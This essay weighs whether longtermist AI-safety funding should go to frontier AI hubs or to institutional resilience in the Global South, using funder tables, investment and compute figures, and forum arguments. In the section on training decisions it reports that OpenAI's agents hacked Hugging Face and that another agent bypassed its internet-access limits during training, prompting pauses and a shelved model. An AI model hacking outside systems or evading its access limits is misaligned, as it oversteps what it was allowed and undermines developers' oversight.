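# Frontier AI Hubs or the Global South: Where Longtermist Money Should Go

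## The dispute and where the money goes now

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. It grew up largely inside effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Most longtermist money today goes to reducing the risk of global catastrophe, and a large part of that goes to reducing risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Longtermists disagree about where in the world to spend it. Some would put nearly everything into the few places where companies build the most capable AI systems. Others think the rest of the world should get a share, because how well it can withstand and govern AI also shapes the long-run future.

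In *Longtermism and Global AI Governance*, Mubarak (2025), a community builder in Nigeria, argued that longtermists should help low- and middle-income countries build institutional readiness for AI, meaning the laws, trained officials and public bodies needed to govern the technology and respond to its effects. The essay was an entry in the EA Forum's *Essays on Longtermism Competition*, which invited replies to a 2025 Oxford University Press volume on longtermism. Mubarak was replying to Jacob Barrett and Andreas Schmidt's chapter on the political institutions that might safeguard the far future, and thought such discussion drew too heavily on American and European examples.

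Mubarak raises an objection: "Shouldn't we prioritize where the cutting-edge labs are, Silicon Valley, London, Shenzhen?" Mubarak replies that longtermism also concerns "the global distribution of resilience", but concedes that the labs would matter most if a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) appeared tomorrow. If AI instead changes societies gradually, Mubarak argues, then who benefits, who loses and who governs matter just as much. This argument depends on change being gradual, which Mubarak says many experts think is more likely, without naming any.

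Mubarak voices the objection on behalf of an imagined critic, so its best arguments are missing. But real people hold it too, including some who have considered the question from the Global South's perspective. One reader of a survey of Latin American AI safety work had studied the options for early-career Chileans entering the field, and was a little sad to conclude that most of the strongest opportunities are in the US, China, the UK or the EU.

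### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a hundred million people would not qualify if humanity recovered within a century. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would qualify, even if it came to power without killing anyone. Mubarak warns of a two-tier world, in which a minority enjoys the benefits of AI and the majority bears the risks. A longtermist has to ask whether that arrangement would last. If it would fade after a few decades, there are still good reasons to fight it, but they are the ordinary reasons for fighting inequality.

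This separates the dispute from an older one about whether to help people now or later. A reader of Mubarak's essay worried that a future-focused framework might harm regions already burdened by poverty and fragile infrastructure. Mubarak answered that stronger institutions help with both present and future crises. That may be true, but the case for spending longtermist money there has to rest on the long-run effects, with any present benefits a welcome extra.

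Resilience is a society's ability to avoid, withstand and recover from harm. If an AI-assisted cyberattack targeted a national power grid, for example, patched software might stop it. Failing that, manual controls could keep hospitals running, and a trained crew with spare parts could restore power elsewhere within days. Some countries have a lot of this capacity and others have very little, which is what Mubarak means by the distribution of resilience.

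Marginal value is the good that the next dollar does, as opposed to the average good done by the dollars before it. An institute's first specialist in testing AI systems for dangerous abilities may do a lot of good, and its fiftieth much less. Grantmakers reason this way. Luke Muehlhauser works at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, known until recently as Open Philanthropy. In the discussion under his post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a commenter named five organisations that he thought could each absorb another $10 million, and asked why they were not fully funded. Muehlhauser gave several reasons, one of which was that a group might do some good with more money, but too little to meet Coefficient's bar at the current margin. So neither side in this dispute has to show that its preferred region matters more overall, and someone who thinks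 the hubs are far more important could still want the next million to go elsewhere.

### Two rough labels

A frontier AI hub is a place where companies build the most capable AI systems or where officials directly regulate them. The San Francisco Bay Area and London clearly qualify. China's main technology cities are a safer example than Shenzhen alone, because Huawei and Tencent have their headquarters in Shenzhen, but DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and several other leading Chinese developers are in Beijing. Washington and Brussels also count because of their regulators, though neither is a centre for building frontier models.

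"Global South" is an even looser term. It usually means the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. China fits both categories because it has frontier developers and its leaders regularly present it as a member of the Global South, so a grant to a safety group in Beijing counts as funding for both a hub and the Global South. Other labels move the boundary but don't settle it. *A new writing series*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, uses "Global Majority" for a list of regions that includes Oceania and the Middle East but leaves out East Asia, and therefore China.

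Even without China, the countries of the Global South have little in common. India has a huge software industry. Singapore is richer per head than most of Europe and has its own AI safety institute, but definitions differ on whether it belongs to the Global South. A Brazilian author who recently surveyed the field in Latin America calls Kenya the only Global South member of the international network of such institutes, which is right only if Singapore, also a member, is excluded. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, most people live without electricity. An argument for training AI evaluators in Bangalore may be a poor one for training them in Kinshasa, and the phrase "fund the Global South" doesn't distinguish between the two.

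The other side also confuses paying for AI safety work in a hub with paying an AI company. Some hub money pays for outside scrutiny of hub companies. One large recent recipient, Redwood Research, studies how to keep control of AI systems that might act against their developers. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a recommendation of more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. It also mentions that Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the hack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

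The distinction is not always clear. Years ago Coefficient made a grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and another commenter under Muehlhauser's post called that grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Coefficient also invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it gives the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in those companies when it makes policy grants. The charity reports that Coefficient may have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, but nobody yet knows what the shares will be worth. AI investing may therefore end up sending a large sum to the Global South as bed nets. That is worthwhile, but it does nothing for institutional readiness, and it is not longtermist spending.

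### The money in late 2026

Manifund, itself a small funder, keeps a running digest of who gives what to AI safety. These are its figures for six funders as of 1 November 2026. Manifund warns that many are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
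| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M |

The full table lists seven more funders. The expected 2026 totals for all thirteen add up to about $1.85 billion, with some money counted twice where one funder gives through another. Coefficient supplied roughly 72 percent of the recorded total in 2025 and is expected to supply about 54 percent in 2026. The field is becoming less dependent on one giver, but by less than the number of funders suggests, because Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund share a major donor. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds most of Coefficient's giving with his wife, Cari Tuna, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder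 of Skype, provided the rest.

Coefficient Giving's own figures differ slightly. It reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026 and $352 million in August alone. Those numbers cover technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people to work on a problem). Manifund reached its higher 2025 figure by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. The public lists also omit Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. These differences do not change the order of magnitude.

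The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, deserves more caution. It is Manifund's estimate of the year's total, based on the foundation's statement in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". By November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. The word "resilience" could also mislead, because the programme's description doesn't single out countries with weak institutions. It covers defences against biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The 2026 figure for Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, is also uncertain. The $200 million comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down, and Longview now says only that it expects 2026 to be substantially bigger than 2025.

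Astralis, a British foundation with a Swedish sister, is the only one of the thirteen funders whose profile names a region outside the West as a focus. It funds AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and work on AI progress, safety and governance in Europe. Its named grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Astralis deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months and planned to raise around $100 million in 2026, though it may not grant all of that money in the same year. Manifund doesn't say how the funding is split between Asia and Europe. Astralis is a counterexample to the claim that longtermist funders look only at San Francisco and London, but it is a mixed example of support for the Global South, since Singapore is rich and China builds frontier AI.

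The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller than these, but people without an institution could apply for its grants, which were typically $10,000 to $150,000. EA Funds closed it in August 2026. Its outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, to for-profits and to work close to policy. The fund had already shrunk from $5 million or $6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025. Most of the remaining money went to existing applicants, and around $0.9 million seeded a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which also makes early-stage grants to individuals and new organisations. EA Funds had helped fund community programmes in Latin America, so the closure could matter more there than the fund's size suggests. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether it will, because the successor is three months old and none of its grants are public.

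### Where it goes

There appears to be no count of AI safety grants by country. The most likely place to find one is Trace, a grants database that Manifund launched in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* (2026) describes how to look up grants by organisation or funder and break down funding by cause area, but doesn't mention country. By November the database held more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion. Anyone can download it, so someone could probably produce a count by country, but they would need to read the entries carefully because a recipient's address doesn't always show where it works. For example, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation and grantmaker, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, so a count by address would place all its work in California, including the in-person courses it helps to run in Buenos Aires.

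The remaining evidence is circumstantial, but most of it suggests that funding favors the AI hubs. The OpenAI Foundation is hiring for 15 roles, all in San Francisco. The AI company Mercor accepts applications to its new $5 million safety fund only from the US and the UK. The Foresight Institute, which funds work on AI for science and safety, strongly prefers people who will join its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, though it has added a small community node in Cape Town. By contrast, the Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund, which has €50 million to give over three to seven years, states no geographic focus. All of these details come from Manifund.

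The Latin American survey's Brazilian author guesses that Coefficient, the principal funder of AI safety capacity in the region, has given roughly $800,000 there in total, across a handful of grants. This personal estimate is cumulative, whereas the totals in the table are annual, so dividing one by the other gives no exact ratio. But even if the true sum were ten times the guess, it would equal only about 2 percent of what Coefficient gave worldwide in 2025. By comparison, Kairos, which supports university groups and other routes into AI safety, announced a single field-building grant of $50 million from Coefficient for two years of work. The low figure for Latin America might reflect a shortage of good proposals or a considered judgement that the hubs matter more, so it does not show that Coefficient is making a mistake.

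It might also reflect a shortage of people to read the proposals. Longtermist grantmakers' attention is currently scarcer than money. Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that when a post stays empty, the money usually sits in an account for another year. A grantmaker with too little time has to choose between assessing a $50,000 grant to an unfamiliar group in Nairobi and a multimillion-dollar renewal in Berkeley. When Muehlhauser pointed out that several colleagues had come to the job straight from university, a reader replied that all of them had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Small grants can still be made quickly. BlueDot has made 1,181 "rapid grants" worth about $3.5 million in total, and it decides on an application in five days on average.

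### The people

The AI safety field is small. McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, a total of 1,100. McAleese's total for 2022 was 400. McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

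Readers found errors in both directions. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, counted 18 technical staff there, where McAleese had 10. This reader also noted that the method misses academics outside self-described safety organisations and many Chinese groups, and expected the total to be too low overall. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff belonged in the count. McAleese agreed that the figure measures people at AI safety organisations. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* (2026), from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a newer estimate that is higher but vaguer, of "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI. That category is broader, so the difference between the two numbers is a poor measure of growth.

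McAleese's tables also show roughly where organisations are based. They list five Chinese organisations, with about 45 staff between them, and seemingly none based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Yet the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has a couple of hundred members, who run weekly workshops and publish research on standard topics in the field. They do much of this as volunteers and at weekend hackathons, so a count of full-time staff leaves them out.

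## The case for funding the places where frontier AI is built

People who want longtermist money to go to the frontier AI hubs draw on four independent arguments. The first is that a few companies and governments control which AI systems get built. The second is that influence in general is concentrated in a small number of people, so finding them is worthwhile. The third is that researchers do better work when they live near other researchers. The fourth is that good done in rich countries may spread further into the future than good done in poor ones. The first argument is the strongest. The fourth is the most notorious, but it has very little to do with AI safety grants.

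### Who decides what gets trained

Suppose the main danger to the long-run future is an AI system that its makers cannot control. If the people who decide whether to train that system, how carefully to test it and whether to release it all work in a few buildings in San Francisco, a researcher who gives them a better test, or a regulator who makes them use it, lowers the risk for everyone on Earth. A well-run ministry in Lusaka could limit the damage from smaller accidents, but it can't lower that risk. People who hold this view put prevention far ahead of everything else because an existential catastrophe is, by definition, one from which nobody recovers.

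Investment in AI companies is concentrated in the United States. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, American AI firms received $194 billion in venture capital (investment in young private companies) in 2025, about 75 percent of the world total for AI. The EU received 6 percent, and China and the UK received 5 percent each. The rest of the world, including Canada, Israel and Japan as well as all of Africa and Latin America, shared roughly $21 billion.

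The *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) (2026) measures private investment instead, and puts the US total for 2025 at $285.9 billion. That is more than the OECD's venture capital figure for the whole world, so the two measures are not interchangeable. The Next Web (2026) reported from the same survey that China's figure was $12.4 billion and that California alone received $218 billion of the US total. The true gap with China is smaller because, as Quartz noted, the comparison omits the government guidance funds through which the Chinese state invests.

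Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, which is also concentrated. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the US and about 10 percent in China. Ownership is even more concentrated. By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, but that figure excludes smuggled chips, which could make up around a third of China's real total.

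| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI venture capital received, 2025 | about 75% | 5% | OECD |
| AI computing power added since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models produced, 2025 | 50 | 30 | The Next Web, from Stanford HAI |

The last row weakens the case for putting all the money into California. China's count of notable models doubled in a year, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI (2026). If control matters most, a safety group in Beijing or Hangzhou has almost as strong a claim to funding as one in Berkeley.

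A defender of the hubs could answer that Washington also influences frontier AI development in China. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese firms can buy or make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. A policy grant in Washington might therefore affect what Chinese developers can train, which most grants in most capitals could not do.

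Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the top frontier developers. A Microsoft data centre that runs a bank's customer service, for example, adds to the American share but gives nobody influence over the next frontier model. The country shares are therefore mostly useful for seeing where governments could intervene, and fewer companies make training decisions that matter than one would expect from the totals.

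The best evidence of how much those decisions matter comes from the summer and autumn of 2026. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the part of its training that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as OpenAI (2026) recounted in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

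In September another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It had planned to release the model to the public in October.

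Two companies made all of these choices about their own systems. One choice kept a model with a known safety problem from the public, in the Global South as well as in rich countries. A grant to a health ministry or a regional training programme could not have done that as quickly.

It's less clear that any grant to a hub caused the pauses. Incidents inside the companies prompted them, and a funder who wants credit has to show that people it funded changed what the companies did next. One suggestive link is that Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. That work probably improved what outsiders know about the incident, but it's much harder to tell whether it made a pause longer or a safeguard stronger. The pauses with a stated length were also short, and a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so a funder would need some influence at several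 companies to slow the whole field.

### A few people with most of the influence

In 2025 the median venture capital deal in AI was worth $5 million, but a few enormous deals raised the average to $35.8 million. The five largest made up about a quarter of all the money, according to the OECD. If influence over AI follows the same heavy-tailed pattern, persuading one of the right people could do more good than persuading a thousand others.

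*An Elephant in the Community Building room* (Kaleem, 2023) applies this reasoning to effective altruism's own recruitment and describes two strategies. "Global EA" spreads the movement's ideas as widely as possible, because almost anyone can do far more good than they otherwise would. It funds groups in countries outside the main centres of power, and at universities that few future decision-makers attend. "Narrow EA" tries to win over the small number of people with extreme influence or potential. Kaleem grew up in South Africa, moved to the US for university, and then spent years working with student and local groups there. He had once believed strongly in Global EA but had unhappily come to favour Narrow EA.

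Kaleem's reasoning was partly about cost. Flying someone from South Africa or India to a conference in the US or UK often costs about four times as much as a local attendee's travel, and organisers also have to sponsor visas. He saw no clear sign that people from far away were more skilled, and recruiters were far from running out of candidates in the US and UK. Applying this to himself, he concluded that a graduate from Boston could have done his job, which would have saved the expense of moving him there. He also said he might be wrong, because he had little empirical evidence, might be undervaluing diversity, might be posing a false choice between the two strategies, and was assuming that money would stay scarce.

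That last assumption is much weaker today, at least for AI safety, where funders now have far more to give. Four times the price of a train ticket is also very little compared with a researcher's salary. Even in 2023, some readers thought the calculation supported the opposite conclusion. Linch, a commenter, put the one-time cost of moving someone at $5,000 to $100,000, for what could be a lifetime of useful work. Another, Yellow, argued that if the price of a plane ticket determines whether someone is worth hiring, the job can't be worth much. Yellow also suspected that the staff time needed to vet and hire one local candidate might cost more than Kaleem's move.

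Yellow's point about staff time suggests a better version of the cost argument for 2026, now that grantmakers are shorter of time than money. An applicant from Lagos may take longer to check than one from Stanford whose referees the grantmaker already knows, although a funder could shorten the check by hiring someone who knows Lagos.

The commenter freedomandutility made the fullest case against the narrow strategy. They argued that culture shapes which causes effective altruists choose, so a movement that draws on every culture should choose better. They also argued that many of the best projects in biosecurity, global health and farmed animal welfare need people in low- and middle-income countries who have local knowledge and some standing. They did not include AI in that list, which makes sense to someone convinced by the argument about control, because knowing Nairobi well helps a great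 deal in changing Kenyan policy but very little in changing a training run in San Francisco.

titotal raised a problem that does reach the training run. Effective altruists seek power over AI, in the ordinary sense of the word, and titotal was glad that people with ethical goals should have some. But if everyone who gets that power comes from one privileged and rather similar group, blind spots and self-interest will creep in, and the group may end up serving itself without meaning to. This is a serious worry for anyone who thinks a few people will shape the long-run future. It is also compatible with Narrow EA, since, as Kaleem pointed out, a recruiter who wants the most talented people in the world has reason to look for them in many countries. Taken that way, titotal's point favours bringing a wider range of people into the hubs, and says less about funding work elsewhere.

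Others asked whether a small group should try to steer society at all. James Herbert thought that doing so without broad participation was probably unethical, whatever the effect on existential risk. Chris Leong replied that in a true emergency, almost nobody would let the world end just because the people able to act weren't diverse enough. Herbert granted the point but was wary of it, since anyone certain enough of the danger could use it to justify nearly anything. Both seem right, and a funder that relies on the emergency argument should be able to say what it would refuse to do.

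A country with very few people can have outsized influence in multilateral organisations, so a few well-placed officials there could matter a great deal. This reply was new to Alex D, a firm supporter of the narrow strategy, who thought it a very good argument. It follows the same logic as the narrow strategy, since it also favours concentrating on a few influential people, but in different countries. It is unclear how much influence these officials could have over frontier AI, because no multilateral body decides what OpenAI trains.

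Much the same applies to large countries outside the usual list. The forum post *Which longtermist hubs do we most need?* starts from places where longtermists already had a presence, including San Francisco, Oxford, Washington and London, or were trying to build one, such as Brussels and Beijing. It then argues for New Delhi. India has the world's third-largest economy adjusted for prices, is growing fast, and borders China. The post suggests that longtermists may have overlooked it partly because of where the movement began. So even a funder who accepts that influence is heavy-tailed has to check whether the current hubs are where the influential people are, or only where longtermists already have contacts. The ranking by freedomandutility kept Oxford and Harvard at the top, but put Delhi and Nairobi ahead of Durham and Sussex.

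### Working near other researchers

Firms and workers in the same trade gather in the same places, and economists usually give a few reasons for this. In a big cluster, an employer with an unusual vacancy is more likely to fill it, and specialised services can find enough customers to survive. People also learn from each other over lunch or when they change jobs, including things nobody would bother to write down, such as which approaches have already failed. Someone who tests AI systems in London can hear about a new failure from a friend at a lab months before a paper comes out.

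The productivity gain is measurable, at least for inventors. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) followed 109,846 inventors over time. The ten largest clusters hold 69 percent of American inventors in computer science and 77 percent of those in semiconductors. When inventors moved to a city with more inventors in their field, the number and quality of their patents rose. Because the study compares the same people before and after a move, the result does not simply reflect big clusters attracting better inventors.

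In Moretti's main estimate, inventors in a cluster that is 10 percent larger produce roughly 0.7 percent more patents each year. That compounds to about 5 percent for a cluster twice the size, and would come to a bit over a third for one a hundred times the size, if the relationship holds over such a large range. These gains are substantial for a national economy, but for a funder they are smaller than many differences in pay between countries. A researcher in San Francisco who costs three times as much as one in Bangalore would need some other advantage to justify the price. There may well be such an advantage, since salary hardly matters if the only person who can solve a problem wants to work in Berkeley.

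The estimate is also hard to apply to safety research, because safety researchers, unlike inventors, rarely aim for patents. They want a lab to adopt a safeguard or a government to require one, and a paper that nobody acts on achieves little, however good it is. Moretti also compared American cities, which share a language, a legal system and a visa regime, so his results can't show how Berkeley compares with Nairobi. And if safety researchers learn from lab engineers over lunch, the engineers learn too, and some of what they learn will help them build more capable systems faster.

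The AI safety field is so small that even fifty researchers in one city would form a major centre. The productivity argument therefore supports gathering researchers together, which a funder could do in Singapore or Buenos Aires. But researchers have already gathered in San Francisco and London, so newcomers there benefit immediately, while a new centre would have few people for its first several years.

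The US still has by far the most AI researchers and developers, but the number of AI scholars moving there has also fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. A plan that relies on bringing the best people to California has become harder to carry out, whether they no longer want to come or can't get in.

### Saving lives in rich countries

The oldest of the four arguments comes from Beckstead's (2013) doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He argued that what matters most, from a global perspective, is how our actions affect the general course of the next millions, billions and trillions of years, though he admitted he was not very confident of this.

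One way to affect that course is through what Beckstead called ripple effects. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child has a better life, which is the benefit most people think about. The child may also earn more as an adult, the parents get time for other things, and the school can spend its resources elsewhere. Each of those changes affects more people, who affect others in turn. He compared this to economic growth. If an economy had been a little larger two centuries ago, the extra wealth would probably have compounded. If ripples last long enough, they could matter far more than the cure itself.

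Rich countries produce more innovation and their workers are more productive, so saving a life in one of them may have larger ripple effects. In the passage that made the dissertation notorious, Beckstead wrote that it now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

Other things are far from equal, and critics quickly raised the difference in cost. Suppose it costs $5,000 to save a life with bed nets in a poor country and $5 million to save one in a hospital in a rich country. The ripple effects of saving the life in the rich country would have to be a thousand times more valuable to break even. Beckstead's claim is about the value of saving a life, not the cost, so this objection doesn't refute it. But at prices like these, a donor should probably still buy the nets, even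 if Beckstead is right.

Critics also pointed out that countries develop. A ranking of countries by innovation in 1960 would have put South Korea near the bottom, but its factories now make much of the memory that AI chips need. A similar ranking in 1200 would have put upper Mesopotamia, where the engineer al-Jazari was designing elaborate water clocks, above England. An argument about millions of years therefore can't rely heavily on which countries are rich this century. The comparison with economic growth doesn't clearly favour rich countries either, since a poor country that is catching up can grow much faster than a rich one.

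A worker's productivity depends heavily on where they work. The same person can earn several times as much after moving from a poor country to a rich one, and more than ten times as much if they come from some of the poorest countries. Economists call this difference the place premium. Low output in a poor country often reflects bad roads, unreliable power and weak institutions more than the workers themselves. Someone who wants larger ripple effects could therefore help those people move, or help fix what holds them back at home. Both options seem to follow from Beckstead's premises at least as naturally as saving lives in Switzerland does.

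Some readers objected on moral grounds to any argument for shifting resources from the worst-off to the best-off. Beckstead had said early on that he was setting aside justice and special obligations and asking only how much good various outcomes would do. That is a fair approach for a dissertation, but nobody can use this passage to decide what a donor ought to do without also considering some of what he left out.

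This argument mostly doesn't apply to AI safety funding, though. Beckstead distinguished broad ways of shaping the far future from targeted ones. Saving lives and improving education are broad because they rely on indirect effects that nobody can foresee, while deflecting an asteroid is targeted because it addresses one specific threat. The passage about rich countries compares two broad options. A grant to test whether an AI system will deceive its makers is near the targeted end. Its value depends on whether the test works and whether anybody uses it, and hardly at all on the economic productivity of the country where the tester lives.

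Beckstead thought reducing existential risk was potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, partly because it works even if we know very little about what that future will be like. He also distinguished speeding up development from changing its direction. Much of what an extra engineer contributes would have come later anyway, just as somebody else would have invented the light bulb if Edison hadn't. An extra engineer in San Francisco today might also speed up AI, which many AI safety funders would consider harmful.

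### From the right place to the right grant

A funder who accepts that decisions in the hubs matter most may still not know whether to send the next dollar there. The best-known safety groups in the Bay Area and London already have money, so the case for giving them more depends on what they would do with it. Chris Leong, who leans towards Narrow EA, thought that a shortage of Ivy League and Oxbridge graduates would at some point stop being the movement's most likely cause of failure.

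Moving closer to a lab doesn't guarantee influence over it either, as the criticism of Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI suggests. Safety researchers also have to compete with investors for a lab's attention. American AI firms took in roughly a hundred dollars of venture capital in 2025 for every dollar that Manifund expects thirteen safety funders to give worldwide in 2026, and most of those investors want products released. A safety researcher who moves to San Francisco may get to know the people who decide what to release, but will influence them only if they want the advice or a regulator makes them take it.

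## The case for building resilience in the Global South

Mubarak wrote the essay on global AI governance as an appeal and never set the argument out step by step. A fair reconstruction has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will reshape every society, including those that build none of it. (Empirical)
2. Weak institutions leave some societies far more exposed to the harm. (Empirical)
3. The world could therefore split into a minority that enjoys the benefits and a majority that bears the risks, and the split could last. (Empirical)
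4. Longtermists ought to help prevent bad outcomes that last. (Moral)
5. So longtermists should help low- and middle-income countries build institutional readiness for AI. (Conclusion)

Few longtermists would reject the moral premise, since it is close to the definition of longtermism. The dispute is mostly about the facts. The most important claim is that the split could last, and Mubarak offers little evidence for it. The essay cites an estimate that AI could affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, but that estimate doesn't cover poor ones. It also cites scenarios in which automation displaces 400 to 800 million people by 2030, but that figure is worldwide. The projection that Africa will have close to 2.5 billion people by 2050, more than a quarter of humanity, shows how many people a lasting division would hurt, but it isn't evidence that the division would last.

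The conclusion also needs a premise that Mubarak leaves out, which is that outside money can build these institutions soon enough to matter.

### Mubarak's three proposals

Mubarak's first proposal is to train policymakers in low- and middle-income countries through courses and fellowships in AI governance. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned medical norms that suit Los Angeles better than Lagos. A health official with such training might have known to test the tool on local patients first and caught the problem.

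Mubarak also wants regional bodies (the African Union, the West African bloc ECOWAS and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN) to set up advisory councils on long-term technological risks. One objection is that these organisations already have more urgent crises than they can handle. Mubarak answers that many of those crises, such as food security and climate adaptation, also require thinking beyond the next election or donor funding round. That is a good reason for ECOWAS to want a council, but it doesn't show that anyone would listen to it. Three member states left ECOWAS in January 2025, and a purely advisory council would have to compete with problems like that for leaders' attention.

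The last proposal is to give people from places like Lagos, Nairobi and Dhaka a real role in global rule-making, not token seats. Mubarak thinks this would be fairer and would improve forecasts, because a narrow circle of experts misses risks that outsiders would notice. Neither point settles whether governments in these places could use that role to influence frontier AI.

Mubarak doesn't estimate what any of this would cost or point to an earlier programme that worked, so a grantmaker who liked the essay would still have to do most of the work before funding anything.

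### What resilience consists of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed account of what a resilient society does. It describes harm from AI as a chain of events: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and the use causes an initial harm, which leads to wider damage. Safety work at an AI company aims to change what the company builds and who gets it. Adaptation takes both as given and aims to reduce the damage that follows.

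Societies can build resilience to AI by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them or remedying the harm. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal weapon designs. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by letting very few people open the sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents that the company planted on its servers will make the stolen ones less useful.

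Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to three larger threats. These are some of their examples:

| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked media in an election | Make election interference a crime | Public awareness campaigns, tools that detect AI content | Open investigations, a new election in extreme cases |
| Cyberattacks on vital infrastructure | International agreements to prosecute attackers | AI that finds and patches weaknesses | Backup power for hospitals, practised plans for restarting the grid |
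| AI systems taking over important decisions | Limits on automation until systems prove trustworthy | Human approval for high-stakes decisions, protection for whistleblowers | Removing harmful AI systems from their roles |

Some of these measures are cheap enough for a poor country to manage. Malawi, one of the world's poorest countries, reran its presidential election in 2020 after judges threw out the first result. The fraud did not involve AI, but a court that can annul a fraudulent election can probably also annul one won with faked videos.

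The last row is much less reassuring, because people can remove a harmful AI system from its role only while they still have the power to do so. Bernardi and colleagues offer the examples to generate ideas and make no claim about how well the measures would work. Anyone who mainly fears an uncontrollable AI will find little in the table to change their mind about funding the hubs.

Resilience, as they define it, is the capacity to keep adapting. A society has to spot new risks, choose responses, carry them out, check whether they worked, and start again. A country that copied every measure in the table would still lack resilience if nobody there was watching for new threats.

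Adaptation will probably become more important over time, as AI gets cheaper to build. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. When a capability gets cheaper, more people can build it, so persuading a few companies to be careful with it achieves less. The hubs may still control the newest systems, but older ones can also do a lot of damage.

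### What many countries lack

In a forum post, one writer on AI governance applied this framework to poorer countries and concluded that most won't have the institutional capacity to adapt to powerful, unsecured AI systems by 2030.

The post lists what a country would need. Officials have to know where AI is in use and how it might fail. Hospitals, transport and emergency services need engineers who can keep attackers out, or the money to hire some. Withstanding a biological attack requires decent healthcare and sanitation, vaccination plans, and supply chains that keep working in a quarantine. Governments also need contacts at the leading AI companies whom they can reach at short notice, and competent public bodies that people trust. Few of these needs are purely technical, according to the post, and trust and personal contacts take much longer to build than software takes to buy.

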